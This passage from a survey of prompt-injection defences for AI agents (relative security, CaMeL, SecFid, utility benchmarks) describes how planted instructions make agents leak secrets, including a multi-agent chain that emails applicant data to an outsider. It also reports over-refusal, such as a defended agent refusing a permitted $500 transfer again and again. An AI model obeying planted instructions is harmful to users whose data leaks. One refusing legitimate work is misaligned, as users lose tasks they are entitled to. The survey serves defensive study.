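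Relative security can also disappear when a developer adds a restriction. Suppose a plan emails a secret to the attacker by design, and an attack makes the agent put the same secret in a web address. The agent is relatively secure because the attacker would get the secret anyway. If the developer disables email, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the web request becomes a new leak. The restriction changes the standard of comparison without making anything worse for Alice.

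### The fence theorem

Fenced Summariser works because the monitor removes the dangerous tool in time. Dongol calls this a fence and proves that it works for any plan. Let R be the set of tools that the monitor withdraws when the agent first reads untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whichever text the model treats as an instruction, if the following conditions hold:

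- Every injected instruction makes a single tool call, and the tool is in R.
- Nothing gives the agent a tool in R back later.
- The points at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. They cannot depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that reach them, but neither their timing nor the calls that the monitor denies.
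- The run ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model cannot go on obeying injected instructions forever.

The proof relies on the real agent differing from the reference agent only by making injected calls. The monitor denies each of these calls without any effect that the attacker can see, while the reference agent waits. Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching reference run with the same secrets, attacker text and observations. Dongol checked the full proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step.

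A fence is safe only if it comes before or at the first untrusted read. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is gone. A fence placed after the email but before the secret still exposes any private data the agent already had in memory.

The limit to single calls also matters. In another example, Poisoned Variable, the injected instruction is a small program that makes no calls. It overwrites text that the plan will later send, so the plan's own call leaks the secret. A fence cannot stop this attack, but discarding whatever injected programs write does.

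The theorem compares only runs in which the same number of calls reaches the attacker between one read and the next. It therefore does not cover an attack that makes the agent send an extra message only when a secret equals 0, although a real recipient would notice the difference.

The threat model does not cover attacks that make the agent cause harm without revealing information, such as by deleting files. It also leaves out systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. Most importantly for developers, it excludes agents in which the language model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one. Such an agent has no plan fixed before it reads untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

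### Secure agents that do nothing

A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so it does nothing either, and no leak is possible. Dongol therefore stresses that developers must check task completion separately. The definition improves on noninterference by permitting useful disclosure, but it does not measure whether the agent is useful.

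The same problem occurs in less extreme cases. Dongol models a reported attack on agents connected to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The user asks the agent to look at and address the open issues in a public code repository, and an issue planted by the attacker gets the agent to publish private data in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A fence that withdraws the pull-request tool when the agent reads the issue stops the attack, but it also blocks any pull request the agent may need to address the issues.

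In another of Dongol's examples, private data is labelled and a monitor refuses to send anything computed from it. The agent has to answer an email using the user's private notes, so the monitor blocks every reply, including legitimate ones. The agent is secure however the model that reads the email behaves, but it never completes its task.

### Judging the context, and permitted leakage

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, judge each action in its context, which includes the user's request, everything the agent has done so far, its memory, and a record of who may access what. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

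- Task alignment: the user's objective is permissible, and the run so far serves it.
- Action alignment: the action itself serves the objective.
- Source authorisation: every instruction that led to the action came from an authenticated source, or the action serves the objective.
- Data isolation: the origin of any data in the action has permission to send it to the destination.

An indirect prompt attack occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. A cooking agent that follows a recipe website's instruction to bake something at 350°F has not been attacked, because the user asked for help with cooking. But it is an attack if an email tells a summarising agent to forward all customer data and the agent does so.

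As written, though, the third condition adds nothing to the second, because any action that passes the test of action alignment also satisfies source authorisation. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, a recipe website tells the agent which payment method to use when it orders ingredients. The purchase serves the user's objective, so their combined formula would allow it, but they call it a violation.

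Applying the framework also requires functions that no program can reliably compute. These determine which inputs acted as instructions, where those inputs came from, what the user wants, and whether the run and the action serve that goal. Siu and colleagues present them as ideal specifications that real defences can only approximate, for example by asking another LLM. A defence built this way has an error rate, so evaluating it raises the same measurement problems as attack success rates.

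Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, keep closer to noninterference but vary the untrusted text instead of the secrets. The designer specifies a violation, Bad, which is something the output must never contain, and a leakage function L, which extracts from a piece of untrusted text whatever the agent may legitimately use. Let O be text chosen by the attacker and O₀ harmless text with L(O) = L(O₀). The agent is secure if

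|P(Bad given O) − P(Bad given O₀)| ≤ ε

for every attacker with realistic computing power, where ε is a small tolerance. The agent may respond to the permitted part of a document, but nothing else in the document may make a violation noticeably more likely.

Their experiments test a much narrower property. They plant exact marker strings and check whether two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, reproduce them. A marker in the output proves a violation. Its absence does not certify the agent, because the model might have paraphrased a secret or revealed it indirectly. Alpay and Alpay therefore also record whether the defence removed the marker before the model could read it. If a defence leaves a marker visible with probability q, the model invents a removed marker with probability at most δ, and a later check misses a share r of violations, then the probability that a violation gets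 through is at most

r · (q + (1 − q) · δ).

For example, if q = 5%, δ = 0 and r = 10%, the bound is 0.5%. The bound is only as reliable as the values of q and r, which an adaptive attacker may be able to raise.

The definitions give different results for Meeting Reply. Siu and colleagues do not discuss it, but it would probably be an attack under their framework, because the email comes from an unauthenticated stranger and Alice authorised her agent to send her calendar only to people who request a meeting. The same action would be secure if whoever judges alignment took Alice's objective to be sharing her availability with anyone who wants it.

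Under Alpay and Alpay's definition, whether an agent is secure depends on Bad and L. Suppose Bad means that the reply contains the calendar, and L records whether an email is a genuine meeting request. The attacker's email and an ordinary greeting then have the same permitted content, but only the attacker's email makes the agent reply with the calendar, so the agent is insecure. If Bad instead means that the reply contains any private data other than the calendar, the agent counts as secure.

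| Definition | What the designer must specify | Meeting Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Secrets and what the attacker sees | Insecure, even without an attack |
| Declassification | The same, plus what each task may release | Secure if the policy releases the calendar |
| Relative security | Plan, monitor, what the attacker sees, and what injected instructions can do | Secure |
| Contextual security | Authenticated sources, permissions, allowed objectives, and how to judge alignment | Insecure if only meeting requests justify a reply |
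| Noninterference with permitted leakage | Violation, leakage function, policy and tolerance | Depends on the violation chosen |

Relative security gives the most sensible answer if Alice cares only about who can learn what, because the attacker gained nothing they could not have had otherwise. If she objects to strangers giving her agent orders, relative security is the wrong definition, and contextual security comes closer to what she wants.

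### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt to build an agent around a guarantee. It uses two language models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program asks for it. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security policies.

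Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm. The program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and emails him. The privileged model never reads the channel messages, so text planted in them cannot add a step to the program. But the planted text can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The policies are meant to catch this, for instance by blocking emails to an address that came from an untrusted source.

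*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee in two parts: control-flow integrity, and enforcement of the policies by the interpreter on every tool call. Control-flow integrity means that the agent can follow only the paths allowed by a plan made from trusted information, though untrusted data may still decide which of those paths it takes.

That last freedom can matter a great deal. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without its policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The agent kept to that program, but the program let the file's author choose which tool to call, and two attacks succeeded.

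CaMeL also lacks a proof that its labels catch every forbidden flow of information. Garby and colleagues found that a program can reveal a secret through a variable that it changes only when the secret has a certain value, because CaMeL labels the variable only if the change takes place. Dongol describes how a program in CaMeL's normal mode can leak information in a related way, by sending one of two harmless constants depending on an answer from the quarantined model. A stricter mode is meant to close this channel by also labelling values according to the decisions that led to them.

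A system of several CaMeL agents does not inherit the security guarantee that each agent has on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three of them and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database and returned its contents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent included a summary of this data in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database reached the third agent's planner, which added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, much as parameterised queries keep the two separate for a database.

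### How many tasks CaMeL completes

The benchmark *AgentDojo* contains 97 tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 attack cases. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on it with the policies switched on. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent's model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | ASR, no defence | ASR, CaMeL |
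|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% | 26.5% | 32.3% | 0.0% |

With the two more capable models, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The difference is small for Llama only because that model completes few tasks even without CaMeL. The gap also narrows during attacks, because they often divert the undefended agent from its task. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 40.7% of attacked tasks and the undefended agent completed 59.8%.

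Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, with no user to approve actions that the policies blocked. In practice, some of the lost tasks would pause for approval instead of failing. The team was also comparing CaMeL with its own defence. The other groups that have rerun CaMeL were likewise comparing it with defences they had built, but they found similar or larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks.

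The policies account for much of the loss. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without policies, and 37.5% with them on both models tested. They attribute the lower figure to policies so strict that many tasks become impossible. Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's loss on AgentDojo "comparatively modest", which seems to fit the runs without policies much better.

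*MetaPermit* (2026) reports that with the model MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL usually retrieved the right information but stopped before doing what the user had asked. Its programs ran without errors but were incomplete. Many of the attacks it stopped therefore occurred in runs that did not help the user either. A better planner could reduce these failures, but not the ones caused by policies.

Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on a second benchmark because CaMeL fixes its program before starting, and the steps in that benchmark depend on what the agent finds along the way.

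Garby and colleagues show that a stronger proof doesn't have to make an agent more restrictive. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program written in it. Because language models are random, the property concerns the probabilities of different outputs. It does not cover what an observer could learn from a program failing to finish. Programs can use an explicit command, endorsement, to declare that they will trust a particular untrusted value. The model must write its endorsements before the agent reads any real data.

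With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share that CaMeL completed with policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both targeted a task in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies, and the attacker replaces the file's contents. The program had endorsed the file, so these two successes do not contradict the theorem. Without endorsement, no attack succeeded on the two models they tested this way, but the share of tasks completed fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. The results cover only banking, where each system attempted 16 tasks three times.

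### What proofs and rates can each establish

A proof covers attacks nobody has thought of yet and any number of tries. As long as the conditions of the fence theorem hold, an attacker's thousandth attempt to extract Alice's account number fails just as the first did. By contrast, if each try has even a very small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds can become large over many tries.

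Trying to prove a property can also expose flaws that barely affect the measured attack success rate (ASR). When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems of several agents on a benchmark, the ASR was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. A tester who saw only the 0.2% would have had little reason to suspect that the security guarantee no longer held. Separating the channels for instructions and data lowered the ASR only slightly further, to 0.0%, but made an important improvement to the guarantee.

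However, a security proof applies to a model of the application, which may differ from the application itself. Dongol cites an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, in which a document made the assistant store an instruction that affected later conversations. A defence that restores tool access at the start of each conversation is secure only if nothing carries over from earlier ones. Testing the running application could reveal such a mismatch even if nobody suspected it.

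Attack success rates (ASRs) can also show partial improvements. Dongol's model assumes the worst possible LLM, which ignores any marks on untrusted text, so marking the text and asking the LLM not to obey it achieves nothing. Real LLMs can behave better than that. Hempel and colleagues found that repeating the user's task after the untrusted text cut the ASR for Qwen3.6-35B from 28.3% to 14.4% and left the share of tasks completed almost unchanged. A worst-case proof could not show this gain. An adaptive attacker, however, might well undo much of it.

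Hempel and colleagues combine the two approaches in their own defence, Kairos. It isolates the agent so that, whatever the model does, no action takes effect outside until a monitor releases it. This guarantee assumes that the isolation works and that the monitor sees every channel. It does not cover which actions the monitor should release. When the monitor released only actions that fixed rules could approve, the agent completed 42.7% of AgentDojo's tasks. When another language model judged the doubtful cases, the agent completed 85.1%, with an attack success rate of 2.7% and no measurable loss of security compared with the strict version. On a related benchmark, where the attacker rewrote each attack over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded. The successful attacks involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judging model mistook the document's instructions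 for the user's.

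## Measuring utility: blocked requests, worse answers and lost content

The share of completed tasks, used above to compare CaMeL with Kairos, measures only part of an application's utility. A defence can also make answers vaguer, leave a sentence out of a translation or ask the user to approve every step. Researchers measure these losses in different ways, and a defence can do well on one measure and badly on another.

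### Blocking harmless requests

The simplest measure is the false positive rate, which depends heavily on which legitimate requests the evaluator chooses. NotInject, for example, is a test set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite filter blocked 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while another filter, LLaDA-Guard, blocked none in either group.

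Real requests may be harder for a filter to classify correctly than sentences with trigger words added. For example, an engineer's question about how a known attack works is harder than a recipe that contains the word "ignore". *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that NotInject's creators warned that the dataset may underestimate how often filters block realistic prompts from varied fields. *PIDS-Bench* therefore uses harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections.

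The position of a request in the prompt can also affect whether a model refuses it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes a test with two harmless tasks in one prompt. In many cases, models trained to resist attacks refused the second task more than half the time, and in some, 90% of the time, although they handled the same task correctly when it appeared alone. A test set with one task per prompt would not reveal this problem.

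### How small losses add up

An agent may need many tool calls for one task, and a filter that checks every call can make a mistake each time. Suppose it wrongly blocks each call with probability f, independently of the others, and a single block ruins the task. The share of n-call tasks that remain intact is then

(1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 2%, the share of tasks left intact is 82% for 10 calls, 67% for 20 and 36% for 50. To keep 95% of 20-call tasks intact, the filter would need a false positive rate of no more than about 0.26% per call. A low rate per call can therefore still disrupt many tasks, which is one reason to measure whole sessions, as D-SEC does with its session completion rate.

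The formula underestimates the share of intact tasks if the filter's mistakes are concentrated in a few tasks. If the filter blocks 10% of calls in one task out of five and none in the others, the average is still 2%, but 82% of 20-call tasks remain intact. If the filter's mistakes are random, allowing one retry per call raises the intact share to 99%.

However, a defence that rejects something in the task will probably reject it again. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, describe an agent that had to check a bank balance and transfer $500 if the balance was above $1,000. Its model had been trained to resist prompt attacks. The agent checked the balance, refused to make the transfer, and repeated the same refusal until it reached the limit of ten steps.

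### Completing tasks, with and without an attack

A task can fail even if the defence blocks nothing, for instance because the agent has lost information it needed. *AgentDojo* defines benign utility as the share of user tasks completed with no attack present, so these failures lower it too.

The loss of utility can be large compared with the protection gained. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks, tests the filter PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Fewer than 10% of fixed attacks succeeded without the filter and none with it, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated by the benchmark still succeeded 8.2% of the time against the filter. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and 22 tasks were completed, so a loss as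 large as the first guard's was avoidable.

Small differences in benign utility are harder to interpret. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, an agent that completes about 60% in a single run has a 95% margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces this uncertainty, but details of the setup can also affect the scores. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when threatening words were added to a tool's name, benign utility fell by 5.4 points on tasks that needed the tool and rose by 5.2 points on tasks that did not.

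Benign utility also doesn't show whether the agent completes the user's task during an attack. Suppose a planted sentence triggers a filter, which withholds the whole email. The attacker's instruction fails, but the user doesn't get the summary they asked for. If the attacker only wanted to disrupt the user's work, the attack has succeeded. *AgentDojo* therefore measures utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. In *CT0*, a guard based on fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

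The two measures can move in opposite directions. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with Meta-SecAlign, a method that teaches a model to answer the user and ignore instructions in untrusted text. At the gentlest training setting, benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 66.3% to 60.0%, while utility under attack rose from 53.6% to 59.9%. If a share π of tasks contains an attack, the overall share of completed tasks is

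(1 − π) · benign utility + π · utility under attack.

In this case, training increases the total only if attackers target more than about half of all tasks. A developer might still want the training, because it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 23.8% to 5.9%.

Such a calculation requires both measures to use the same user tasks. On WASP, a web browsing benchmark, Shilov and colleagues used 37 tasks without attacks and 84 combinations of tasks and attacks. Llama 3.3 70B trained with Meta-SecAlign scored 62.7% on the first set and 79.8% on the second. The two sets contain different mixtures of tasks, so the higher second score does not mean that attacks help the agent.

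### Giving worse answers

To find out whether a defence affects a model's answers, researchers can run standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, or have another model compare answers. Checking whether an agent made the right booking doesn't measure how well it explains a contract or solves a maths problem. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, used both methods on Llama 3.3 70B. Before defence training, the model scored 44.2% on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers. It scored 38.7% after training with the original version of their method, SecAlign, and 44.7% with the revised version, Meta-SecAlign.

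Whether a loss appears can depend on the format of the test. Shilov and colleagues gave the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B school maths problems from the GSM8K test. When the prompt contained only the problem, the model scored 92.2%, close to the undefended model's 93.0%. When one worked example came first, its score fell to 2.0%, while the undefended model scored 93.7%. The defended model often answered an example instead of the final question. On MMLU, a knowledge test, it scored 28.4% with five examples in a single message, but 81.7% when each example was a separate turn of the conversation.

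Meta-SecAlign also made the model worse at longer conversations. Shilov and colleagues wrote 100 conversations, each with three unrelated requests, one of which came with untrusted data. The undefended model carried out 97% to 100% of the requests at every turn, while the Meta-SecAlign model carried out 43% of second-turn requests when the data arrived at that turn. In one conversation, a user asked about Thai food, then supplied the name of a biscuit recipe, then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie. The Meta-SecAlign model answered both later requests with instructions for Pad Thai.

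The model refused nothing in that conversation, so counting refusals would not have revealed the harm. Single-question tests would have missed it too.

### Dropping content

An answer can read well and still lack something the user needed. If a translator omits one sentence from a long letter, a reader who doesn't know the original language can't tell. Fidelity is meant to measure this harm. It is the extent to which a model keeps text that looks like an instruction but that its task requires it to treat as data.

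Hermon and colleagues built the benchmark SecFid to measure it. They insert a question, called a probe, into a document and look for three outcomes:

- Executed: the model answers the probe as if it were an instruction.
- Processed: the model treats the probe as part of the document.
- Ignored: the model does its task as if the probe were not there.

An ordinary test attack often cannot distinguish a model that treats planted text as data from one that drops it. Suppose the task is to list all universities mentioned in a document, which names the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Iowa. If the planted text tells the model to respond with a particular word, both models will list the same two universities.

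SecFid instead inserts "What state is Stanford University in?", and the output differs depending on how the model treats the question. A model that ignores it lists two universities. A model that processes it as data also lists Stanford, because the document now mentions it. A model that executes it answers "California".

The benchmark contains 1,168 examples: 307 in which the model counts items, 310 in which it lists them, 278 translations and 273 edits. A program detects execution by checking the output for the answer to the probe. It also compares the output with two reference outputs, one that includes the probe as data and one that omits it. Anything that matches neither, such as a refusal or an answer on another subject, counts as "other". Because execution is checked separately, an output can count as both executed and processed, for instance if the model translates the question and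 then answers it.

Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations of models, defences and reasoning settings. Their SecAlign models are the revised version, Meta-SecAlign. DefensiveTokens, another defence, adds a few optimised tokens to the input. The table shows percentages of outputs, with "other" calculated from the published rates for "processed" and "ignored".

| Model and defence | Executed | Ignored | Processed | Other |
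|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 | 42.1 |
| With Meta-SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 | 6.9 |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 53.7 | 37.7 | 8.6 |
| With ASIDE | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2 | 3.5 | 57.1 | 39.4 |
| With Meta-SecAlign | 0.7 | 29.0 | 70.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.2 | 18.6 | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| With DefensiveTokens | 3.1 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 11.7 |

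Every defence made the models execute fewer probes and ignore more of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign and DefensiveTokens provided almost the same security, but DefensiveTokens made the model ignore probes about twice as often.

### Repair and suppression

To see where the security came from, Hermon and colleagues looked only at examples in which the undefended model had executed the probe. A defence repairs such an example if the model now processes the probe as data, and suppresses the example if the model now ignores the probe.

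On Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign repaired 54.0% of these cases and suppressed 36.6%, while DefensiveTokens repaired 26.8% and suppressed 60.3%. The attack fails in both outcomes, so an attack success rate would score them equally, but only repair helps someone who needs a complete translation.

Suppression is harmless in some tasks. For example, a summary of product reviews loses little if it leaves out a sentence telling readers to disregard the other reviews. Hermon and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on how much harm a hijack or a lost passage would do. They also reduced suppression with further training.

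### What counts as faithful

SecFid's main scores are

security = 1 − share executed, and
fidelity = 1 − share ignored.

By these measures, undefended Llama 3.3 70B has the highest fidelity of all the configurations, 96.5%, with 47.8% security. With Meta-SecAlign, the model's security rises to 99.3% and its fidelity falls to 71.0%. Hermon and colleagues conclude that no configuration achieves both high security and high fidelity.

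But this definition of fidelity counts every output as faithful unless it is labelled "ignored". If a user asks for a list of universities and a successful attack makes the model answer only "California", the user has no list. The output still counts as faithful, because it matches neither reference and is labelled "other". For undefended Llama 3.3 70B, 39.4% of outputs are labelled "other". The definition can therefore make an easily hijacked model look better at preserving content than it is.

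It also distorts the comparison of defences. On Llama 3.1 8B, ASIDE has a fidelity of 75.3%, slightly above Meta-SecAlign's 73.9%. But the model processed the probe in only 39.6% of cases with ASIDE, compared with 67.0% with Meta-SecAlign.

Hermon and colleagues also define a stricter measure, safe processing, as the share of outputs that process the probe and do not execute it. Based on the rates in the table, safe processing for Llama 3.3 70B is at most 47.8% without a defence, because the model executed the probe in all other cases. With Meta-SecAlign it is at least 70.1% − 0.7% = 69.4%. The defended model is therefore clearly better by this measure, although its fidelity score is 25 points lower.

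Chen and colleagues found something similar when they asked the two models to rewrite commands without carrying them out. The Meta-SecAlign model paraphrased them correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. Training a model to ignore planted instructions can evidently make it better at handling commands as data.

Suppression still loses content. Meta-SecAlign raised the share of probes that Llama 3.3 70B ignored from 3.5% to 29.0%, and a silent omission may be harder to notice than an obviously wrong output. Evaluators should therefore report the share of probes ignored as well as the share processed safely.

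In a 252-scenario version of the test for agents, three commercial models executed no probes, so hijacked outputs cannot have inflated their fidelity scores. Those scores ranged from 53.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which shows that models with the same measured security can preserve different amounts of content.

The 99.3% security score comes from fixed probes, so it gives little evidence of how the model would perform against an adaptive attacker. Shilov and colleagues trained an automated attacker against the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B and reached an attack success rate of 82% on a different benchmark. It is unknown whether such attacks would also change how much content the model preserves.

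### Losing memories

A defence can also remove content before the model starts to answer. Memory poisoning plants false information in an agent's long-term memory. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how much four defences against it reduce an agent's utility when there is no attack. The agent read the first 150 turns of each of five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran every configuration three times.

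Two of the defences, a search for attack phrases and a check on where text came from, never blocked anything. The second could not block anything because the data did not record where text came from. A third defence used a language model to screen each turn and blocked 9 of 2,250 turns. The fourth, a reranker, used a language model to judge each memory when the agent retrieved it, and dropped 2.2% of them.

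Since the agent retrieved ten memories per question, a 2.2% drop rate would affect about 20% of questions if the drops were independent. The actual figure was 14.9%, because the drops clustered in certain questions. A blind audit of 50 drops found that the memory's content justified only 2. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory that was relevant to the question.

Even so, the reranker had no detectable effect on accuracy. The estimated change was +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8. A previously correct answer became wrong in only 3 of the 26 relevant cases. In the others, the agent may have had the same information in another memory, or been unable to answer the question anyway. Accuracy on these questions therefore did not reflect most of the losses, which could matter more if a user later asked about something that depended on a missing memory.

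Bhowmik also shows how easily an evaluator can blame a defence for a loss of accuracy that has another cause. An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the defended agent used a different model from the undefended one. Changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 were too few to distinguish from zero.

The screening defence appeared to raise accuracy by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit because blocking a turn changes which memories the agent extracts afterwards. The agents with and without the defence therefore no longer answer from the same store. In one conversation, variation in the extracted memories changed accuracy by 9 points even with a defence that blocked nothing.

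### Adding time, tokens and interruptions

Two defences can produce equally good results but need very different amounts of computation. In Bhowmik's tests, the phrase search and the origin check needed no extra tokens. Screening each turn added 1.5% to the agent's token use, the reranker added 3.0%, and all four defences together added 4.5%. These increases are small compared with Progent's roughly 15-fold increase in model calls. Training a model to resist attacks takes computation up front but adds none to each later request.

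Token counts do not include the user's time. If a defence asks for approval before 2% of tool calls, and the requests are independent, it would interrupt about a third of 20-call tasks at least once. Users might welcome some of these requests, such as one before a large payment, but those who receive too many may start approving them without reading.

Benchmarks usually have no user to answer an agent's requests for clarification. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports AgentDojo tests in which no attack succeeded against an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the agent often put off payments when the user had left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification.

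A benchmark exaggerates the loss of utility if it counts every question to the user as a failure, and hides that loss if it treats every question as approved. Evaluators could simulate the user's answers and report how many tasks the agent completes and how many questions the user gets per task.

### Why two studies of trained agents disagree

Studies of defence training report very different effects on agents. Li and Zhao found that models trained with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step, before reading any untrusted text, on 47% to 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with about 3% for the base models. The StruQ models mostly wrote tool calls that the software could not interpret, while the SecAlign models refused to use their tools. By contrast, Shilov and colleagues reported that SecAlign raised the benign utility of Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo from 53.7% to 67.0%.

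The table compares results from AgentDojo tests in which successful attacks were not a goal. Li and Zhao's figures are the completion rates they report.

| Study | Base model | Training | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Li and Zhao | Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 86.6% | 80.4% |
| Li and Zhao | Llama 3 8B | Their SecAlign | 86.6% | 63.9% |
| Li and Zhao | Mistral 7B | Their SecAlign | 50.5% | 1.0% |
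| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Original SecAlign | 59.8% | 6.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | 59.8% | 84.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| Shilov and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | 53.7% | 67.0% |
| Shilov and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Meta-SecAlign, gentlest setting | 66.3% | 60.0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the training method, which has an original and a revised version. Shilov and colleagues call the revised version SecAlign. Both versions train the model to prefer answering the user's request over answering an instruction planted in the accompanying data. The original version always puts the planted instruction at the end of the data, and Chen and colleagues found that the model learns the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction it reads. When an agent begins a task, the last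 instruction is the user's own request. A model trained with the original version gave an empty reply when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

The revised version puts the planted instruction sometimes at the beginning and sometimes at the end, and uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples. Benign utility was 84.5% with both changes and 15.5% with either change alone. All these results are for Llama 3.3 70B, so model size cannot explain the difference between the two versions. Li and Zhao's own results support this explanation. They also tested Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B, where it failed at the first step on only 5.2% of tasks. Their range of 47% to 77% leaves out this result.

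Li and Zhao's version of SecAlign also seems to have taught models to refuse. In their sample training data, a user asks for the contents of a file that includes a planted instruction. The preferred answer says that the model cannot execute instructions from files, and does not list the contents. In Chen and colleagues' method, the preferred answer does what the user asked. Training on refusals probably explains why Li and Zhao's models declined to use their tools even before they had read a file.

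The completion rates in the two studies also appear to measure different things. In every row of Li and Zhao's results, completed tasks and tasks that ran out of steps add up to about 100%, so almost no tasks are recorded as finished with a wrong answer. That is hard to believe for such small models. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B completed only about 25% of the easiest AgentDojo tasks under attack. Li and Zhao's 86.6% is therefore probably the share of tasks the agent finished, correctly or not.

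Li and Zhao's StruQ version of Llama 3 failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but still completed 80%, so it must have recovered from most of those failures. They also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of tool results, which makes their completion rates a poor measure of performance on ordinary text. The phrases cannot have caused the first-step failures, because the agent had not yet read any tool results.

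The improvement in Llama 3.3 70B is also unusual. The undefended model often failed to write a usable tool call or repeated calls in a loop, and the training happened to correct this. When Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on three other models, benign utility fell by one to two percentage points on each. Shilov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B lost 6 points at the two gentlest training settings and 36 at the next. Developers using Meta-SecAlign can therefore expect a small loss on tasks like AgentDojo's with careful tuning, but it may be severe without it.

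The two teams' results differ by 17 points even for the same trained Llama model. Shilov and colleagues left out five long tasks and limited the length of each run, which may account for some of the difference. Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

Shilov and colleagues' own defence, Heads of Security, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds small adjustable gates to its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text influences the next word. The gates change how much influence untrusted text has. With this defence, Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.2% on the maths problems with one worked example, where the Meta-SecAlign version scored 2.0%. Its benign utility on AgentDojo was 58.5%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, the gates reduced benign utility from 33.7% to 18.3%, while Meta-SecAlign raised it to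 41.7%. Which defence preserves more utility therefore depends on the task.

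## D-SEC: one model of attackers, users and defences

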